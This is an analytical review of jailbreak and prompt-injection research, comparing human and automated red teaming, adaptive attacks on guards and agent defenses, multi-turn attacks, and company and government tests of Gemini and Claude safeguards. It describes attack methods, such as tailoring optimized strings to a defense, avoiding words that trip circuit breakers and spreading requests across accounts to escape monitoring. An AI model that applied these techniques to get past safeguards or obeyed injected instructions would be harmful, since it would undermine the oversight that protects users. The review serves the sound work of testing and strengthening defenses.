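In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested four jailbreak defenses built on Llama-3-8B: circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training (LAT) and DERTA. LAT trains a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its internal states. DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

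The automated attacks were six published programs, including GCG and PAIR, run at their default settings on 240 HarmBench behaviors. The human attackers were experienced red teamers who typed into a chat window and could not see the model's internals. Up to three of them worked independently on each behavior, for at most 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it.

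| Attack success rate (%) | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single automated attack | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| People | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |

Cygnet is proprietary, and Li and colleagues took its automated figures from Zou and colleagues' paper instead of running the attacks themselves.

The study mainly reports that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that had reported single-digit attack success rates. This is true of LAT and Cygnet, but the success rate against circuit breakers was lower, at 51.7%, and DERTA had already done badly against the automated attacks.

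A difference in setup probably doesn't explain why people broke circuit breakers much more often than automated attacks did. GCG succeeded 2.9% of the time and PAIR 5.4%, close to the 2.5% and 7.5% that Zou and colleagues had reported, while people broke the same model on about half of the behaviors. Ranking the defenses by automated attacks also seems to give the wrong order, since Cygnet looked stronger than circuit breakers against those attacks but weaker against people.

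Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful jailbreak conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts in total, an average of more than five each. Some came from a separate experiment on a model whose developers had tried to remove its dangerous biological knowledge.

The red teamers' comments show how they adapted to each defense. Several noticed that circuit breakers produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they asked harmless questions to find those words and then avoided them. One red teamer relied on another tactic against Cygnet because it worked so often, but had to find a different approach for LAT, where that tactic was almost useless.

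Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison. The human attackers could hold a conversation, change the model's randomness setting and send as many messages as they could fit into 30 minutes. The automated attacks used a single turn and ran for a set number of steps. Human red teaming also cost far more. The study is good evidence that the automated tests made these defenses look much stronger than they were, but it doesn't show which human advantage was responsible.

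### The same attack with and without a guard

Attack programs can adapt too. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer open model, using requests from HarmBench. They compared the unguarded model with versions guarded by Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens inputs, or SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules in a stored memory of risks.

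The fixed tests used plain harmful requests and attack prompts that other researchers' programs had generated in advance. The adaptive tests used AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that query the guarded system and revise their prompts based on its answers. The last column shows results for the researchers' own defense, Self-Evolving Defense (SED).

| Attack success rate (%) | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
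|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 25.9 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| Precomputed attack prompts | 25.6 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| X-Teaming | 50.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 17.8 |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about two-thirds of the precomputed prompts that would otherwise have worked, and almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's. With the guard, the precomputed prompts succeeded 8.2% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo's 97.9%, a gap of about 90 points. Most of that gap comes from the stronger attack, since AutoDAN-Turbo also beat the precomputed prompts by 72 points on the bare model. The rest comes from the guard, which lowered the success rate of the precomputed prompts by 17 points and that of AutoDAN-Turbo by almost nothing.

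A defense can make an attack take more effort even if the success rate stays near 100%. On a sample of 100 behaviors, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 4.1 rounds to jailbreak the bare model, 5.7 with Llama Guard 3 and 7.9 with SafeHarbor. SafeHarbor nearly doubled the number of rounds, but this matters less for an automated attack than it would for a person doing the work by hand.

The 98% figure also comes from one unusually vulnerable model. On two other open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3% and 19.4% of the time with no guard. Llama Guard 3 lowered those rates only to 29.3% and 16.6%, and SafeHarbor to 23.1% and 12.2%. The adaptive attack's success thus depended much more on the model than on either guard.

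SED did far better than both. After each successful attack, it writes a general rule about what went wrong, and it adds the most relevant rules to the model's prompt for later requests, so during the test it learned from the programs attacking it. Nobody designed an attack around SED, for example by wording requests so that it looks up irrelevant rules. Its low rates need an outside re-test, as the perplexity filters' did.

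### Tailoring an attack to the defense

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompt injection defenses against an attacker with full access to the agent, the defense and the prompts. Three of the defenses detect injections, four change the agent's input (for instance, by repeating the user's request or rephrasing the untrusted text), and one retrains the model on past attacks.

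Zhan and colleagues used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction, such as to move money or send someone private data. They tested two agents, one running on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B. Two of the eight defenses did not suit the Llama agent, so they tried those only on the Vicuna agent.

The fixed attack, a bare instruction, succeeded 56% of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent. The defenses mostly lowered these rates, in one case to 12% on Vicuna. Zhan and colleagues then added a string optimized for each defense, usually with a version of GCG, which raised the success rate above 50% for every defense on both agents.

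Adaptive attacks often succeeded at a higher rate against the defended agents than the fixed attack did against the undefended ones. The defenses probably did not make the agents easier to attack. The fixed attack had no optimized string, so the gap combines the effect of optimizing at all with the effect of optimizing against a particular defense.

Zhan and colleagues separated these two effects for a perplexity filter and for paraphrasing, the defense that rephrases untrusted text. They compared strings optimized against the undefended agent with strings made to get past the defense:

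| Defense | Agent | ASR, string made without the defense | ASR, string made for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacks in both columns use optimized strings, so the differences of 26 to 52 points are a fair estimate of what tailoring an attack to the defense adds. For the perplexity filter, tailoring included switching to an optimizer that writes more fluent text.

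Each set of strings was also tested against all the other defenses. Strings made for a defense usually worked best against it, and against the strongest defenses they did much better than the other strings. This comparison is a good way to isolate the effect of tailoring because every attack has the same access to the agent and runs on the same cases.

However, it measures tailoring by an attacker who can see everything. An attacker who can only query the system can still tailor an attack by trial and error, as AutoDAN-Turbo did. Nasr and colleagues' search attack against MELON also usually succeeded on one model without any information about the defense.

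Zhan and colleagues used small models and did not measure how the eight defenses affect ordinary tasks, so their results are a poor guide for choosing among them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven of the prompt injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. They used AgentDojo's fixed templates and six programs that revise an injection after seeing how the agent responds, and compared the most successful attack of each kind against each defense. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the defenses was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks had low success rates, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B the average gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage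 points.

Much of these gaps could come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, because of the cost, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked from cases that were vulnerable. If an attack succeeded on half of the 40 and would have failed on all of the other 380, its success rate over the whole set would be under 5%, though that is an extreme assumption.

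Comparing defenses within each test avoids this problem because the cases are the same. He and colleagues did this while developing their own defense, which trains a model on attack examples and has it reason about whether each action serves the user's task. An early version cut the success rate of fixed attacks it had not trained on from 33.3% to 4.2%. Against a search program, the rate fell from 57.5% to 27.5%. The training therefore reduced the success rate by about seven-eighths on the fixed attacks but only about half under search.

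The finished version, called RETA, kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10% on both models. This result also needs independent testing, because RETA's designers ran the attacks themselves and, with 40 cases, a single success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

### Attempts and feedback

An attacker who makes 15 attempts has more chances to succeed than one who makes a single attempt, and can also learn from the first 14. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran an experiment that separates these two advantages. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injection and leaks of private data. In one, a model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers.

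A language model acts as the attacker for up to 15 rounds. Each round opens a new session, so the defending model has no record of earlier rounds, while the attacker receives its earlier attempts, the answers and the scorer's feedback. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served in both roles across 945 contests.

In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising. The abstract for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference gives slightly higher 15-round figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, from an earlier version of the analysis.

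Devina Jain and colleagues tested whether 15 attempts would have been enough without feedback by hiding the history from the attacker in three scenarios. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with its history and none without it, with 15 attempts in both cases. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defending model, which was supposed to reject unsafe code, had approved a version that the attacker had repaired.

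The experiment is small, and the true rate without history could be as high as 10%. An attacker that starts from the same instructions every time probably keeps proposing similar attacks, so more varied attempts without history might have done better. Even so, it is the most direct evidence that feedback explains more of the rise than the number of attempts does.

Another experiment by the same researchers shows why attacks collected in advance miss many weaknesses. They replayed the unchanged inputs from 62 successful contests against all three defending models. The inputs worked again on the original target in 67.2% of trials, but on the other two models in 11.8%.

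The overall figure combines different results for different models. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but inputs that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed attack set is therefore a much harder test for some models than for others, depending on where its prompts came from.

Devina Jain and colleagues also tested a simple guard against this kind of attack, a paragraph in the prompt telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The paragraph eliminated all 23 successes in two scenarios where the attacker claims false authority, but in a scenario about leaking another user's password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests with or without it. The guard evidently covers one type of attack. Nobody told the attacker about the paragraph, so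 even in the two false-authority scenarios, the guard may fail against an attack tailored to it.

### Turns

If a conversation counts as a jailbreak when any of its answers is harmful, a ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances, so comparing it with a single prompt is unfair. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) proposes either giving the single-turn attacker ten attempts too or scoring only the last turn of the conversation.

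Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks on 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (May 2026). In the conversations, the attacker could reword a refused request, take on a role or escalate gradually.

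The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Rates against Anthropic's Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. The highest multi-turn rate was 88%, against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut that rate roughly in half.

By contrast, Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-turn attack success rate but the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, about 8%. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 95, so the 8% figure could be off by five or six points. An error of that size would not reverse the pattern for all three models if the gaps between their single-turn and multi-turn rates are large.

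Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models' own safeguards are not enough. The Amazon result does little to serve that interest, which is a small point in the study's favor. The bigger problem is that the conversations gave the attacker feedback and several chances as well as more turns. Cisco's results show that a single-turn score poorly predicts how a model will do against a persistent attacker, but not that conversation length causes the difference.

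Devina Jain and colleagues have a possible explanation for results like Amazon's, though they tested other models and mostly prompt injection. When they repeated some of their contests with a defending model that remembered the earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It fell further, to 14.8%, when they also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. A model that remembers five suspicious requests has more reason to refuse the sixth, so an attacker may be better off starting a new conversation.

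Li and colleagues' red teamers had the same problem with circuit breakers. One gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to start again or go back to an earlier point. More than 91% of their successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try in a single turn, so it isn't clear how many needed the extra turns.

Two other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the type of attack. One of them, *David vs. Goliath* (2026), used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to get another AI agent past its guardrails. The attacker's best success rate during training was 73.1% with a single turn and 77.4% with up to three. In both cases it settled on short, direct messages.

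*APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. Attacks that relied on a forged receipt succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Extra turns made little difference for the other types of attack, so an average over all types would have shown a large multi-turn effect that came almost entirely from forged receipts.

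Extra turns seem to help when an attacker has to establish something before making the request, such as a false record or a harmless-looking topic. In other cases, much of the apparent benefit probably comes from having more attempts and seeing the model's replies.

### The attacker's skill

Some programs are also better at attacking than others. In the contests that Devina Jain and colleagues ran, all three attacking models had the same number of rounds, received the same kind of feedback and faced the same opponents. Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Testing with only GPT-5.4 would have made the defending models look about a third as vulnerable as testing with only Opus. Some of the difference may come from attacking models refusing to write attacks.

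In an open competition on the same benchmark, participants wrote their own attack software around one small model, gpt-oss-20b. The best entry's success rate was 23 points higher than the worst's, so skill in building the attack matters even when the model is the same.

The contribution of human skill is harder to judge. People did better than the six programs that Li and colleagues ran, even though two of the programs, including GCG, could use the model's weights and people could not. Experience probably helped, since most of the red teamers had already tested at least three leading models before release. But they had no technical training in biology, and when they attacked the model that lacked dangerous biological knowledge, they struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit. The red teamers then beat the six programs combined by 25.6 points.

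In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest, people as a group also beat the search program, but hundreds took part. None of these studies tested people and programs under the same conditions. A fair test would give both the same chat window and number of messages, and let both choose when to start a new conversation. Li and colleagues suggest restricting red teamers to a single turn. That would show how much the extra turns had helped, but people could still learn from each failed attempt, so it would not separate the effect of their skill from that of the feedback.

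## Safeguards of deployed models under open attack

Safeguards might hold up better when a company builds them for its own products, because the company expects attacks, can hire people to attack its system before release, and can change a safeguard after someone breaks it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of attacking their own systems, and government testers have attacked several companies' products. The attackers usually got through, but breaking the strongest safeguards took many hours of work.

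### How Google DeepMind attacked Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, from May 2025, covers prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In its test cases, a user tells Gemini something private, such as a passport number, then asks for a summary of an email or calendar entry that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the private detail to the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the DeepMind team scored each injection on 500 conversations not used to design it.

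The team wrote four attack programs and reported success rates for three of them. TAP and Actor-Critic use a language model to propose and revise injections in ordinary prose. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps the ones that make the attacker's function call more likely, so its strings look like GCG's. The team used the fourth, which rewrites successful injections into many variants, mainly to produce training data. A highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

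The team then tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, in a calendar scenario where three attacks (TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search) had each succeeded at least 96% of the time without a defense. They tested each defense twice, first with injections that the attacks had optimized against the undefended model, then by running the attacks against the defended model. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each test.

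| Defense | What it does | Attack made without the defense | Attack made against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Describes injections in the prompt and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
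| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an injection has taken place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Has a separate model read the untrusted text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has a separate model read only the user's request and Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The gaps are mostly smaller than in the academic re-tests, probably because the fixed injections were already strong. The programs had optimized them against the same model, whereas many defense papers reuse a hand-written template. Adapting could still improve a single attack a lot. For example, it raised Actor-Critic's success rate against spotlighting from 18.0% to 82.4%.

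In eight of the 24 pairings of an attack with a defense, adapting made the attack less effective. The most misleading case is the retrieved data classifier, which let through 68.2% of attempts with the best fixed attack but only 14.8% with the best adaptive one. A team that ran only the adaptive test would have thought the classifier fairly strong. The researchers suspect that some defenses give the optimizer a poor signal without making the model any safer, which is how the perplexity filter stalled GCG in 2023. An attacker can use whichever injection works better, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

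### What the perplexity filter caught

The DeepMind team's results with a perplexity filter depended on the type of attack. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, the team set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails. At that setting, it caught 75% of Beam Search's injections on Flash and about 69% on Pro. It caught none of the injections from TAP and Actor-Critic, because those are ordinary prose.

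The filter's partial success against Beam Search didn't carry over to Gemini 2.0, where the best Beam Search injection got past the filter and succeeded 97.8% of the time. Some of the change may come from the metrics, since the Gemini 1.5 figure is the share of injections the filter caught, while the Gemini 2.0 figure is the success rate of the single best injection. A filter that catches three in four injections still fails if the attacker needs only one to get through. The team also warns that results for the two models often conflict and recommends fresh tests for each new version.

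### Gemini 2.5 and the misleading 18%

The user instruction classifier did best because its input excludes the attacker's text. It checks whether Gemini's action makes sense given the user's request. The tested scenario suits this defense well, since updating a calendar entry makes no sense when the user asked for a summary. The team expects the classifier to do worse when the attacker's goal is close to the user's, for instance if the user asks Gemini to forward some emails and the injection changes the recipient.

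To make Gemini 2.5 itself resistant to injections, the team used their attack programs to generate thousands of successful injections, paired each with a safe response, and trained the model on the pairs. They left the calendar tool out of the training data to test whether the resistance carried over to tools the model hadn't been trained on.

They first replayed 1,799 prompts with injections made for Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Then they ran the attack programs against the new model:

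| Scenario | Attack | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

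The training nearly stopped the random-token attack but left TAP almost as effective as before on the unfamiliar tool. The team writes that without the adaptive test they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The same pattern appears in the academic papers, but here the developer found it before anyone else did.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. But a user may want Gemini to share private information with someone they trust. The team also suspects that the warning and the classifiers are overfitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call.

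The team attacked the bare model, so the figures don't show how safe the public Gemini product is with its further guardrails. They also placed no rate limits or monitoring on the attacker, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. On the other hand, the team used the same attack programs to make the training data and to test the trained model, and they say that protection against other kinds of attack can't be quantified.

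### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main published defense against jailbreaks is a pair of filter models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. They reason that one harmful answer would not get a non-expert far toward making a chemical or biological weapon, because that person would need correct help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

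The classifiers learn from synthetic data, which the researchers generate in stages:

- They write a constitution, a list of rules in plain language that describes permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
- A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
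- Other programs translate and reword this material and put it into the style of known jailbreaks.
- A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques writes new attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns.

An input classifier then screens what the user writes, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. The second task is harder, because the classifier has to decide whether to cut off an answer that it has seen only in part. The researchers train it to minimize

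L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first k tokens)), summed over k = 1 to T

where T is the length of the answer, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. L_next rewards ordinary next-token prediction, which keeps training stable, and λ sets its weight. The classifier thus learns to predict after each token how the whole answer will turn out.

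This defense differs from most in the academic studies because its training data includes jailbreaks and because Anthropic can write new rules and retrain it when someone finds a gap. But it covers only the subjects in its constitution, so it does not protect against most of the harmful requests in HarmBench or the general requests on which Cisco found commercial models vulnerable.

### The bounty and the automated test

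Anthropic first ran a bug bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom about 183 took an active part, and told them how the system was built. For a prize of up to $15,000, they had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model scored the answers against a list of expected facts, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

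None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours and are reasonably confident that it exceeded 3,000.

This is a serious adaptive test, but the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical deployment. The most successful participants also tended to exploit the scoring instead of the classifiers, by submitting harmless-sounding rewordings of a question or very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected facts. Only about 16% of a sample of the bounty prompts succeeded when replayed against a model with no safeguards, probably because people had reworded their questions so much to get past the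 classifiers. Normal refusal training lowered the figure to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

The researchers then built a second system, with smaller classifiers, more rules about harmless content and a constitution about chemical weapons. They tested it with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Compute costs rose by 23.7%.

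The evidence that the defense is robust and the evidence that it is practical to deploy come from different systems. Bounty participants attacked the prototype, while the second system's 4.4% comes from a fixed attack set. That set was a good one, with thousands of prompts built from techniques left out of training and some designed to evade classifiers. But its prompts couldn't be adapted to the classifiers' behavior, and the researchers had chosen the blocking thresholds by how well they caught jailbreaks in the researchers' own collection.

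### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by the classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part over seven days, in more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two.

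Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the prompt for others. The other two had answered all eight questions with methods that didn't meet its definition. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, including some it had not promised.

Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. They got immediate feedback from a program on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, though in normal operation it could update them and investigate users who triggered them repeatedly. But the feedback should matter less to an attacker with some expertise, who can recognize a good answer without it.

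Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal concerning gaps. How much partial jailbreaks matter depends on the harm. If a process had ten steps and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar but more generous model, with partial credit, to argue that the classifiers greatly reduce the danger. But real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who fails at step four can come back the next day with another jailbreak. The argument also doesn't apply to a harm that takes only one answer.

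### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with further attacks on the old design, which revealed two weaknesses. The input classifier could miss a harmful request that was spread across several places, and the output classifier could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent without the question. Attacks that exploit these weaknesses also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The researchers were not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

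Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This used 50% more compute than the old pair. To save compute, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer. For a typical open model, such a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier.

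Partial answers caused a problem in training the probe. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something harmful, a standard loss would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm on the shared paragraph, which is wrong in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token by the probe's current estimate of how harmful the text is, so that harmless-looking openings hardly count.

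If the probe is suspicious, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The combination works better than either part because the parts tend to make different mistakes. Bailey and colleagues had evaded probes of this kind on open models, but mostly by optimizing against the model's internals, which Anthropic's users can't see.

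Each version then went through a bounty with eight questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
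| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and easy to verify inside the company. The paper also compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the old design in this table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a small part of that drop.

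The robustness figures don't prove that the final system is stronger than the versions just before it. At the exchange classifier's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the new approach helps. Even that comparison is rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and payments along the way. The zero for the two-stage system may also reflect a stricter standard, because the paper reports only that no jailbreak matched an unguarded model's level of detail on all eight questions, whereas the other rows require half.

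According to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort, although the bounty had recorded none. The bounty also recorded none for the final system, but that doesn't rule out that the same experts could break it.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a red team that attacks safeguards with the companies' cooperation. Davies, who leads the team, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that it looks for universal jailbreaks rather than one-off bad answers. It has attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the safeguards on two OpenAI products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The team found ways past both companies' defenses and then helped to close the gaps.

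Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes some of what the two government teams found. They used prompt injection to get past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also developed a universal jailbreak, and the way it evaded detection led Anthropic to make changes beyond patching that exploit. Outside testers thus helped improve the system before most users saw it, which rarely happens with academic defenses.

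In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which says that the attack produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems and that the team has broken every model it has tested. The targets in the accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, include classifier-based systems that had survived thousands of hours of human red teaming, a description that fits Anthropic's. Unlike the search program that Nasr and colleagues ran against Google's Model Armor and other filters, the attack doesn't need a classifier's scores or gradients, so a company can't rely on keeping those scores secret.

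Safeguards seem to be getting harder to break. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that every system had some weakness, but that the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models. Protection varied widely between systems. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking advice after about six hours.

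Skilled professionals using their own software produced these figures, so an ordinary user would need longer. The institute has good reason to withhold its methods, but this means outsiders can't check what counted as success or repeat the test.

### Gray Swan's contest for agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that Gray Swan, the developer of the Cygnet model, held with the UK institute's involvement. Participants competed for cash by attacking AI agents across a much wider range of harms than chemical weapons. Their tasks included getting agents to write malicious code, produce misinformation and break the rules of their deployment. In one example, a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records. The paper calls this a prompt injection, but under the definitions used here it is closer to a jailbreak because the attacker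 is the user.

Gray Swan adds successful attacks to benchmarks and leaderboards as they come in, so its test set keeps up with current attacks better than a list from 2023 would. But each new model is still tested on attacks designed for other models, and Devina Jain and colleagues found that such attacks often transfer poorly.

### How these cases differ from the academic defenses

Much of the difference comes from a company's ability to change its defenses after someone breaks them. Researchers who re-tested circuit breakers attacked a fixed set of weights that anyone could download, whereas Anthropic can retrain a classifier and did redesign its system after people found ways through. A published test result, good or bad, may therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

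Companies can also monitor for attackers and ban them. The public challenge averaged nearly 900 chats per participant, and in the bounty on the old classifiers, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability for every 53,000 queries. That many suspicious requests from one account would be easy to notice. Automated attacks should be the easiest to spot if they need many queries. But an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. DeepMind left monitoring and bans out of its threat model, Anthropic left them out of its challenge, and neither measured how much they would help.

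Some of the protection comes from secrecy. Sharma and colleagues omitted details of their method for security reasons, although they told the bounty participants how the system was laid out. A test under those conditions represents a real deployment better than one in which attackers have the code, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the details leaked.

The hours that attackers spent are the best reason to think that these safeguards are stronger, but the headline totals overstate the case. The 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first bounty work out to about 26 per active participant, and the 3,700 hours in the public challenge to about 11, so few people can have worked on the problem for weeks. In the later tests, the people who found universal jailbreaks for the old classifiers reported an average of 27 hours, and the one who beat the exchange classifier reported 100.

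By comparison, the search program that Nasr and colleagues used typically got an injection past an academic defense within a few dozen queries. The tasks differ, since a universal jailbreak has to work on many questions and an injection only once. Even so, 27 to 100 hours of skilled work would deter most casual abusers, though not a determined group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it with little effort until the company notices and blocks it.

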